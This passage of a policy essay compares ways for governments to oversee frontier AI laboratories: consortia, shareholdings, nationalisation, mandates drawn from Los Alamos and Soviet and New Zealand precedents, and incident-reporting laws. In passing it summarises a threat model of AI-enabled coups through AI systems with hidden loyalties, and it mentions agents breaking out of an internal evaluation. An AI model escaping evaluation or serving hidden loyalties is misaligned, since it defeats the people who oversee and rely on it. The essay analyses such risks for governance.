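These ranks (1 is best) are Belfield's judgements, and many of them rest on the idea that allies would restrain Washington. But he also expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, whose main protection would be the threat to leave. The computing clusters would be in the United States under American guard, so a departing ally would probably leave its investment behind, which is another case of the hold-up problem. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more leverage than most, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

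The cost argument has also weakened. Belfield expected frontier computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. Anthropic's spending commitments are already on that scale, which suggests that private investors will put in more than he expected, at least while the boom lasts.

The partners could abandon the consortium fairly easily after its pilot project by declining to pay for the next stage. Belfield proposes that the consortium later absorb the remaining private projects and that chipmakers sell to it preferentially, perhaps even exclusively, which would leave no independent frontier laboratory to go back to.

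### The state as shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of its shares. It received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. With an ordinary minority stake like this, the state shares in the profits and losses and may vote its shares, but it learns little more than other investors do. It can leave by selling its shares. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that a rise in Intel's share price made the holding worth $61 billion at one point, but its value then fell to about $41 billion.

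A small stake would give a government even less influence over a laboratory that its founders control. At Anthropic, a government that held 5 per cent of the shares, not counting the founders' special share, would have about 2.5 per cent of the total vote, assuming each of those shares carried an equal vote.

In China, state investors buy "special management shares", small stakes, often of about 1 per cent, that come with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to name one of its three directors. That investor could see board papers and object to a decision before it took effect. The US government cannot do this at Intel, although it owns almost 10 per cent of the company. The Chinese state's influence comes from the agreement attached to the shares, so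 other shareholders cannot remove it by outvoting the state.

The nearest American equivalent is the government's "golden share" in US Steel, which lets officials veto some corporate decisions. The R Street Institute says that the Trump administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A veto can therefore be effective, but officials may use it for aims that have little to do with its original purpose.

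A government that wants to restrain a laboratory would find a special share with a veto over dangerous releases cheaper and more useful than an ordinary 5 per cent stake. A board seat is less straightforward because American directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a government nominee might therefore not be free to tell a regulator what they had learned.

### Where the American proposals stand

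The Trump administration has bought shares on a scale with no peacetime precedent. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, and reports that Congress did not approve the programme. Mint counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion, including warrants that the government may later exchange for shares. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of the deal structures is untested, and no single official manages the portfolio.

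Frontier developers came into the discussion in mid-2026. In June Trump described public stakes in AI companies as a possible partnership with the American people. In July, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, reports emerged that Sam Altman had discussed offering the government 5 per cent of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to put similar stakes into a public fund. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks, CoinGape adds. Asked in October about stakes in both companies, Trump said that he might take them, as Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports. He also ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

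By early December these discussions had led to no announced stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and attention had moved to Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) relays a report that White House officials consider Trump's interest serious, though he had not raised the idea with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid. Officials had already disagreed over what to do with any shares in AI companies. In June, TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that Bessent wanted to put them into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Both plans deal with distributing money, and neither would by itself give officials a say over safety.

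Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own enough of AI companies to change what they do. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The president would nominate a seven-member commission, subject to Senate confirmation, to vote those shares and block harmful decisions. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported before the launch that Sanders also wanted the government to have as many board seats as the other owners. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own.

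Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $350 billion. Almost all of that would first go towards paying every American more than $1,000. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money when he announced the plan, so the fund could not count on them for dividends. If it raised the whole amount by selling 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year, its 50 per cent stake in the companies would fall to about 30 per cent in ten years, whatever happened to the share price. The annual payments could gradually erode the control that Sanders wants.

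Sanders released the bill's text on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). TAG24 gave it virtually no chance of passing. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. A Cato analyst told CBS News that the new majority will certainly investigate the administration's existing stakes.

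### Full state ownership

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start its own project to build highly capable AI, much as it had for the atomic bomb. He thought that once officials saw the military importance of AI far more capable than people, and how easily a rival could steal it, they would not leave it to start-ups.

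Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely. The government would have to pay market price for the companies or seize them against strong legal and political opposition. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion this autumn, and Anthropic's briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so buying those two alone could cost more than $3 trillion. Belfield adds that the US government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades.

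A government that was frightened enough might find the money and the legal authority. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington in that direction:

- a model with a widely recognised and dangerous new capability;
- a major training run that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on the models;
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar geopolitical shock.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review reads as early contingency planning.

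Ownership would give the state the right to make every decision and see every document, but not the knowledge to interpret those documents. The state would still depend on technical leaders who could resign, as the US government depended on Oppenheimer. It could in theory sell the laboratory back to private owners, but by then its best researchers and its customers might have left.

### The case against closer ties

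A government that owns part of an AI developer profits when the company moves quickly, but as its regulator it may need to slow the company down. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion. If delaying a dangerous model reduced the company's value by a tenth, a state holding that stake would lose $7 billion on paper.

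One reply is that governments already benefit from AI companies' success through taxes. Another is that a government can separate the owner from the regulator, as Sanders partly does with his independent commission. But the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* tells the commissioners to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and in a case like this they would have to choose between them.

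It also matters how many laboratories the state owns shares in. A state that owned part of OpenAI alone would gain when OpenAI overtook Anthropic. A fund that owned half of every leading American laboratory would gain much less when one took customers from another, and could vote for all of them to slow down together. The fund would still profit from the industry's growth, and its managers would still worry about Chinese competitors.

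Merging the laboratories would do more to end the race between them, which is part of Belfield's case for a consortium. But rivals also watch each other. Amazon, which also develops AI models, reportedly told officials about the flaw in Fable 5. Researchers who distrust their employer can now join a competitor, and customers can compare one company's model with another's. A single project could keep some of these checks by running separate teams. The United States has two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, which review each other's work. However, the same government funds both, so neither is independent of it.

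In 2024, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tentatively opposed a single Western AI project. It thought merging could reduce racing among American companies but might intensify the race with China, and it was more confident that merging would concentrate power.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) develops the point about power. People who seize or abuse power have usually needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. Forethought worries most about systems loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest models. Belfield likewise ranks a national project worst for misuse because a government could use it to undermine democracy.

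The R Street Institute is more concerned about speech. It fears that a government with a say in AI companies would press them over what their models tell people, as it believes American officials have pressed broadcasters by threatening their licences. Its evidence is weaker against small shareholdings than against vetoes and licences, because a government can apply pressure without owning anything. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before announcing the government's stake in the company. The government had no stake in Nvidia this November when, according to CBS News, the White House was instrumental in returning Jensen Huang to the top of the company. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board.

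Private control concentrates power too. Forethought's scenarios include coups by the heads of AI companies, who could build hidden loyalties into models more easily than most officials could. Sanders objects to leaving the technology's future to a few billionaires, and Belfield doubts that any company could legitimately make decisions that affect all of humanity. Voters cannot remove a company's founders at an election, as they can a government.

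Still, a state that owned the strongest models would control them along with the army and police, which companies do not command. The danger is probably lowest when a company builds the models, a regulator can block their release, and courts and legislators can overrule the regulator. Licensing and company regulation fit that division of power better than a merger or full state ownership.

### Comparing the forms

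| Form | Who decides on a release | What the state learns | Main cost | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Laboratory | What the laboratory offers | False reassurance | Either side withdraws |
| Disclosure statute | Laboratory | What the law lists | Staff to check the reports | Repeal |
| Company regulation | Laboratory, within legal duties | Conduct across the company | Examiners, and gaps below the threshold | Repeal |
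| Licence | State, at fixed points | The application and test results | Delay and capture | The regulator withdraws one licence; ending the system takes a new law |
| Procurement contract | Laboratory, except for the state's own use | Performance on official tasks | The price, and growing dependence | Expiry or cancellation |
| Consortium | Lead government, after consulting partners | Most of the joint work | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Partners stop paying |
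| Minority shareholding | Company, unless the state has a veto | What investors learn, or more with a board seat | Conflict of interest | Sale; special rights may need an agreement |
| Full ownership | State | Whatever its own experts can understand | Trillions of dollars at market prices | Sale, if buyers and staff remain |

Pledges suit a period when officials do not yet know what to ask for and laboratories have their own reasons to cooperate. Once officials know which facts they need, a disclosure statute is better because it also binds reluctant companies. Company regulation makes sense while a few large firms do the most dangerous work, but it would cover less of the risk if small developers caught up. A licence is worth the delays when a mistake could be irreversible, provided the regulator has evidence from outside the laboratory and people who can judge it.

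A contract can control how the government itself uses a model, as long as the government has a second supplier. A consortium would need projects too expensive for private investors, and allies with enough leverage to refuse Washington. Ordinary shares can give the public part of the profits. A government that wants shares for safety should ask for a narrow veto and give it to a body that does not benefit when the share price rises.

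The case for full state ownership is strongest in a war or comparable emergency, if officials have good reason to think that no private company can keep a model secure. Even then, the legislature and courts would need to be able to restrain the government as owner, and they are most likely to defer to it in an emergency.

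## Writing the mandate: what the leader decides and what the state reserves

Under any of these legal ties, the mandate must specify which decisions the technical leader makes and which the state reserves. The US government owned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and could have reserved every decision, but its mandate to Oppenheimer was a short letter that left him most of the technical choices.

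### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves ran the atomic bomb project for the army, and the chemist James Conant was his scientific adviser. Their *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) set out two duties for Oppenheimer as the new director: to run the scientific work so that it reached its goals "at the earliest possible dates", and to maintain secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. A Military Policy Committee set the goals. Its members were a general, an admiral and Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, with Conant as Bush's deputy. Oppenheimer had to tell Groves and Conant only what they needed to know for their own jobs.

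A separate commanding officer, who reported to Groves, looked after the troops, the housing and the fences. His guards enforced whatever secrecy precautions Oppenheimer, a civilian, thought necessary.

The University of California handled the laboratory's finances and purchasing under a contract that took effect in April 1943. But the official account, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), describes the university as virtually unrepresented at the site in matters of policy. Security rules kept its officers out of technical and administrative discussions, so the university had little say in what the laboratory did.

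Oppenheimer and a Governing Board of his division leaders settled most questions of design, but Groves had outsiders check their work. In April 1943 he sent five reviewers to the laboratory's opening conferences, including E. L. Rose, a gun-design expert from a machine-tool company. The reviewers approved the physics programme and backed Oppenheimer's view that engineering work on the weapon should start at once, which meant doubling the staff. They also recommended that Los Alamos, rather than the Chicago laboratory, do the final purification of plutonium. Rose showed that the gun could be made light enough for an aircraft because it did not need to be durable. These reviewers knew enough to improve the work as well as check it, which is unusual for overseers.

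Oppenheimer's authority over hiring was less clear. Conant helped free scientists from other war work. The Military Policy Committee discussed individual appointments, and its minutes from about May 1943 record agreement that Commander Parsons of the navy was the best engineer for the job. Parsons later joined the Governing Board. The committee also heard a recommendation to move Mitchell, the head of procurement, to New York, but he was still running procurement at Los Alamos in July 1944.

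An army contracting officer in Los Angeles, Lieutenant Colonel Stewart, could veto salaries. The laboratory sent him and the university a pay scale in June 1943 and got approval in February 1944. Until then, it could not run any system of promotion. Hawkins and colleagues call salary policy the personnel office's greatest single difficulty. They blame much of this on distance, because Stewart knew the laboratory's problems only in outline. They think he should have been stationed at the site, or the laboratory should have had a personnel office strong enough to make its case from afar.

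The bargain over secrecy was the most carefully worked out. The army normally told each person only what their own task required. The scientists thought this would ruin the work, because chemists, physicists and engineers had to work together to solve problems that nobody could foresee. Groves let them talk freely inside the fence in return for unusually strict isolation from everyone outside it. A weekly colloquium gave any scientist on the staff a nearly complete picture of the project. For about a year and a half, the staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943, censors also read their mail.

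Groves also controlled what information entered and left Los Alamos, and his limits hurt the work he wanted done quickly. Los Alamos could discuss chemistry with Chicago but could not compare its needs with the planned output of the uranium and plutonium plants. The Governing Board protested that it could not schedule research without knowing when the material would arrive. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the plants at Oak Ridge until November 1943.

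Oppenheimer had least say over the use of the bomb. The Military Policy Committee favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk as a target in the same meeting where it discussed Parsons, more than two years before a bomb was ready. One reason was that a bomb that failed would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes how an Interim Committee under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, considered the question in 1945. Oppenheimer was one of its four scientific advisers. A group of Chicago scientists urged a demonstration in an uninhabited area first, but the four advisers concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list, and President Truman gave the final approval.

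| Decision | Who made it | Who could check or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Groves | Oppenheimer advised |
| Research and design | Oppenheimer and the Governing Board | Groves's outside reviewers |
| Senior appointments | Oppenheimer | Military Policy Committee |
| Pay | Laboratory proposed a scale | Contracting officer could veto it |
| Secrecy inside the laboratory | Oppenheimer | Army intelligence officer advised him |
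| Exchange with other sites | Groves | Laboratory could protest |
| Overall goals | Military Policy Committee | President |
| Use of the bomb | President | Interim Committee advised |

Groves and Conant had planned to put the scientific staff into uniform once dangerous work began, in 1944 at the earliest. The difficulties they expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear, and they dropped the plan. The state could control the laboratory loosely because it and the scientists wanted nearly the same thing, a bomb before Germany had one. In the delegation model's terms, Oppenheimer's bias was small. A company that earns money from each release and answers to shareholders would probably need tighter limits than he did.

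### From a letter to a yearly appraisal

After the war, the government made the arrangement permanent. Its nuclear weapons laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated, meaning the state owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. Triad, a company whose members include the University of California, now runs Los Alamos. Each year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, sets out what it expects of the contractor. The criteria in NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024) determine how much of an award fee Triad earns, and its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) assesses Triad against them.

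The ratings tend to be high. Triad's overall rating for 2025 was "Very Good", according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of Lawrence Livermore, reports in *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* that the laboratory's contractor earned $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million. If most contractors earn most of the fee in most years, only the last few million dollars are at stake.

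Losing the contract would be worse, but for decades that was unlikely. The government first put the Los Alamos contract out to bid in 2005, more than sixty years after the laboratory opened, according to Fox News' *U. of California Re-Awarded Los Alamos Labs Contract*. The University of California won it again with a new partner, the engineering firm Bechtel, despite what the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* calls repeated security and safety lapses.

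Each laboratory director must also assess the nuclear weapons for which the laboratory is responsible every year and report on their condition to the government in a letter. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* explains that the letters go to the secretaries of energy and defence, who may add comments but must pass them to the president unaltered. The president then sends them to Congress. President Clinton began the yearly assessment in 1995, after the United States had stopped testing weapons underground, and Congress later wrote it into law, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office.

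Under this arrangement, a secretary who wants to reassure the president cannot soften a laboratory director's warning. It does not correct for a director who is mistaken or biased towards the laboratory's own designs, so the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* also lets NNSA set up "dual validation teams" to give the laboratories independent evaluations. A similar rule could protect the findings of CAISI, the American AI testing centre, by requiring its director to send Congress an annual report that nobody else could change.

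By 2014 the rest of the relationship had gone wrong. Congress had asked a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies to examine how the government ran its nuclear weapons work. In *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine (2016) told a House committee that poor relations between officials and contractors had encouraged "burdensome transactional oversight" at the expense of the laboratories' mission. In other words, officials had moved from setting goals to checking individual transactions. Overlapping headquarters staffs at the Energy Department and NNSA had also made it unclear who was responsible for what.

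The panel was unanimous. Its members included a former director of Los Alamos, and someone who has run a laboratory may be quick to find its overseers burdensome, but they also included a former chairman of the federal nuclear safety regulator. Augustine's examples make it hard to argue that the detailed checking kept people safe. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The department's own review blamed tangled responsibilities for several missed chances to prevent the accident. Augustine had found similar confusion when he investigated how a nun and two companions got into a protected area of the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant.

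Officials who cannot judge the science may end up supervising what they can judge, such as purchases, forms and deadlines. Each new check is easy to defend, and an official who removes one will get the blame if something later goes wrong. A mandate can reduce this risk by limiting what officials may ask for as well as what the leader may do. Without limits on requests, managers may spend much of their time answering queries even though the laboratory is formally free.

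### Beria's committee

The Soviet Union pursued the same weapon with much harsher methods. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government created a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The committee could demand labour and materials from almost any part of the economy. A new directorate under Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production, built the plants. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director since 1943, sat on Beria's committee and led the technical work. He could propose which kind of reactor to build and which institute should study a problem, but the committee had to approve the plans, and Stalin could overrule the committee.

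Beria understood little physics and trusted few people. He posted plenipotentiaries, some of them police generals, in the institutes and plants to watch the work and report to him without going through the director. He also had scientists repeat one another's measurements. His spies at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, who had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Beria used this material to check the scientists, and used the scientists to check that the material was not a trick. Kurchatov read the intelligence reports, but most of his colleagues did not know they existed.

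The stolen design gave Beria an independent answer to compare with the expert's, which is what an overseer without technical knowledge most needs. Officials who oversee frontier AI have no such answer. The closest substitute may be a rival laboratory's result on the same question, but that is weak evidence if both laboratories have overlooked the same danger.

Scientists on the project worked under real threats, and after the first successful test, on 29 August 1949, the leading ones received titles, money, cars and country houses. According to one story, Beria decided the honours by asking what would have happened to each man if the bomb had failed, and those he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour. The story may well be invented, but people in the project repeated it.

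Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee and one of the most famous Soviet physicists, wrote to Stalin in October and November 1945 to complain. He argued that the project should look for a cheaper Soviet route to the bomb instead of copying the Americans, and that politicians who gave orders to scientists ought to respect them more. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without knowing the score, and asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee in December. The following year, Kapitsa lost the institute he had founded and had to continue his research at his country house.

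Kapitsa may have been wrong about the technical question, since copying a design known to work was safer. Soviet physicists had their own lighter and more powerful design by 1949, but the leadership wanted the proven one first. He had a point about who should judge the science. His fame and Stalin's regard probably saved him from arrest, and his case would have discouraged a less famous scientist who had read his letters from writing one.

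The Soviet project succeeded in four years, in a country ruined by war. It is hard to say how much coercion contributed. Prisoners dug mines and built plants, and fear must have sped up some deliveries. But the Americans had built their bomb without threatening to shoot anyone, and the Soviet project also had first claim on the economy, gifted physicists who believed their country needed the bomb, and information from Fuchs, which historians commonly credit with saving a year or two.

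The harm was easier to hide. At the plutonium works near Chelyabinsk, the average worker at the first reactor received a radiation dose of nearly one sievert in 1949, roughly fifty times the usual yearly limit for nuclear workers today. When the fuel channels corroded that winter, managers had people remove the irradiated fuel to save the scarce uranium, and Kurchatov joined in. The works poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their water. In 1957, four years after Beria's fall, a waste tank at the works exploded, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

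Beria's methods suited building a bomb, because a test would show whether it worked and nobody could fake the result. No such test could show whether the project's plants were safe. A manager who reported a leak risked punishment for the delay, but might escape it by keeping quiet. A government that threatened AI executives with ruin over missed deadlines or bad test results would give them the same reason to hide problems.

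### New Zealand's inflation target

Central banks offer a gentler way to hold a technical leader to results. Governments like low interest rates before an election, even though low rates can bring inflation afterwards, so many have handed the decision to a central bank. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 is an unusually clear example. The finance minister and the bank's governor signed a public agreement that set an inflation target. The governor then chose how to reach it, and no minister decided interest rates. A board monitored the governor's performance against the target, and the government could dismiss a governor whose performance was inadequate.

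The government could also order the bank to pursue a different aim for up to a year at a time. It had to publish the order, so if a minister chose looser monetary policy, voters would know who was responsible. The agreement also listed events that would excuse the bank for missing its target, such as a natural disaster or a change in sales tax.

The economist Carl Walsh explained in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) why a penalty for inflation can work so well. Suppose output rises one point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and the central bank dislikes inflation but wants output two points above normal. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall in output from that goal.

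If people expected no inflation, the bank would be tempted to create some. People know this, so they expect inflation. In this example, expected inflation settles at 2 per cent, where the harm from a little more inflation just balances the temptation to create it. Because nobody is surprised, the country gets that inflation with output no higher than normal.

Walsh would cut the governor's reward by a fixed amount for each point of inflation. With a penalty of 4 units of loss per point, the temptation disappears and average inflation falls to zero. If a shock would reduce output by two points, the governor can still let inflation rise by one point so that output falls by only one, as it would without the contract. Under a rigid rule of zero inflation, output would fall by the full two points. The government doesn't need to observe the shock, which only the bank may understand, because the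 penalty per point is the same whatever the shock.

In a second paper that year, Walsh asked whether New Zealand's Act was a contract of this kind, and argued that the threat of dismissal could have a similar effect under some conditions. New Zealand officials considered tying the governor's pay to inflation but did not do so, because a bonus for the governor during a recession would have been hard to defend in public.

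The first agreement, in 1990, set a target of 0 to 2 per cent inflation by the end of 1992. The bank met the target about a year early, during a recession in which unemployment rose to around 11 per cent. In 1995 and 1996, the bank's measure of underlying inflation rose slightly above the 2 per cent limit. The board reviewed the governor, Don Brash, and he kept his job. After the 1996 election, a new agreement widened the range to 0 to 3 per cent.

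A much larger miss followed the pandemic. Inflation reached 7.3 per cent in mid-2022, when the top of the target range was 3 per cent. That November the government reappointed the governor, Adrian Orr, for a second term. By then he made interest rate decisions with a committee, and a new law had replaced the 1989 Act. New Zealand has never dismissed a governor for missing the target.

The clause still has some use. Both misses had partly foreign causes, and firing someone for a worldwide surge in prices would have been unfair. The bank also had to explain itself because the number was public. But the economist Bennett McCallum pointed out a deeper problem in 1995, which is that a contract like Walsh's moves the temptation from the central bank to the government. The government has to enforce the penalty and may not want to, since it benefited from the easy money too. A government that profits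 from a laboratory's growth, or fears falling behind China, would have the same difficulty punishing a chief executive who had moved too fast.

### Judging safety before anything goes wrong

A New Zealand central bank governor's five-year term yields twenty quarterly inflation figures, whereas a laboratory's record of never having caused a catastrophe is a single fact and weak evidence that the laboratory is careful. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and a reckless one has a 1 in 50 chance. After five years, the careful laboratory has a 99.5 per cent chance of still having a clean record, and the reckless one has a chance of about 90 per cent. An official who initially thought a laboratory equally likely to be either kind should, after five years without a disaster, put the chance that it is careful at about 52 per cent.

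The official would have to wait nearly 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident, from the record alone, that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. By then the laboratory's methods would have changed many times. A mandate that told a chief executive only to avoid catastrophe would be as hard to check as an inflation target if inflation were measured once in a lifetime.

A mandate for AI therefore has to use things that officials can observe sooner. One is a capability threshold, a description of what a model can do that triggers a duty. For example, once a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, the laboratory might have to restrict access to it and get consent before a wider release. A threshold can take effect before anyone is hurt, but it depends on tests that may be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its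 Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making biological or chemical weapons. A mandate could require such safeguards whenever a laboratory cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The laboratory would then have a reason to pay for better tests.

Another measure is the number of incidents, including near misses, which are much more common than disasters. But a laboratory can lower its count by not looking for them. One that reports twelve incidents in a year may be more dangerous than one that reports two, or it may have better monitoring. Comparing the figures also requires a common definition of an incident and some measure of activity, such as the number of hours that agents ran. Even then, the figures are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for setting a bonus. Penalties should be for hiding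 incidents or reporting them late, since punishing every report would recreate the silence at the Soviet works.

The mandate can also require procedures. It could name the tests that must come before a release, the person who must sign the decision, and how soon management must answer a written objection from the staff. Officials can check within weeks whether these procedures were followed. But the American weapons laboratories ran into trouble with procedures, because a list of required steps can grow until it replaces judgement. The protection most likely to work is to require procedures only for decisions that could do serious and lasting harm. The mandate could also require an agency that wants to add a step to say which of those harms the step would prevent.

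On that basis, the leader of a frontier laboratory could keep control of research directions, model design, hiring, prices and all ordinary releases. The state could require its consent for the first release of a model that crosses a threshold, for removing a safeguard from such a model, and for letting it act on its own in systems such as power grids. The state would also need to reserve a decision over research if the danger could arise before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation. Whoever gives consent should be close enough to the laboratory to understand the request. Stewart's veto over salaries at Los Alamos caused eight months of delay, even though salaries are a much simpler matter than these decisions.

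### When the leader writes the mandate

The closest things to such a mandate today are the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within a year. These documents describe dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards required at each level of capability. They are more technically detailed than anything a legislature has produced, which is unsurprising, since the companies know their models best.

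In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

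The company gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the less careful would set the pace. Some thresholds had proved harder to test than it had expected in 2023, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

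These are serious reasons, and a public change is more honest than a promise the company no longer means to keep. But the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that a lone pause would help nobody, because competitors might also slow down if they had less to keep up with.

The company also had a stake in the answer, because it would have lost customers and investors by pausing, and the people who judged a pause pointless would have had to carry it out. Under the policy's rules, management proposes changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no public body has to agree. If the leader can remove a limit when it begins to matter, officials can use the limit to learn what the leader currently intends, but they cannot rely on it when deciding how much freedom to give the leader.

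California's 2025 law partly turns these documents into mandates. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and penalizes those that don't. A developer can still change its own framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days after making a material change.

New Zealand's target could also be changed, but only if both the minister and the governor signed a new one. A legislature could likewise require a second party's agreement without writing the technical content itself. Laboratories could tighten their frameworks at once, but they would need a regulator's consent, or at least a period of public notice, to weaken a safeguard. If ninety days' notice had been required, Anthropic would have had to announce its plan in November 2025, and Congress and the other laboratories could have responded while the pledge was still in force.

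## Getting information through reports, tests and whistleblowers

Officials learn what a laboratory has actually done from legally required reports, their own tests, and staff who are willing to speak up, since the laboratory's safety framework shows only what it intends to do.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes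 more than $1 billion in damage.

Every covered developer, large or small, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could fail to report an incident without facing a penalty under this law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same size thresholds. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident once they determine, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that one has happened, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The reports will go to DIGIT, a new office inside the state's financial regulator, which will also take reports from the public. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that state guidance sets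 quarterly deadlines for risk summaries, so companies will have less say over when the summaries are due.

The EU's AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that could pose risks across the whole market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, could pose such risks. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A 2025 code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined to sign.

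| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from companies with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline after an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
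| Who can demand documents | Attorney general, in an investigation | Attorney general, in an investigation | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has the strongest power to request more information, since it can fine a provider that withholds documents. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power under SB 53 and can only review what people send it.

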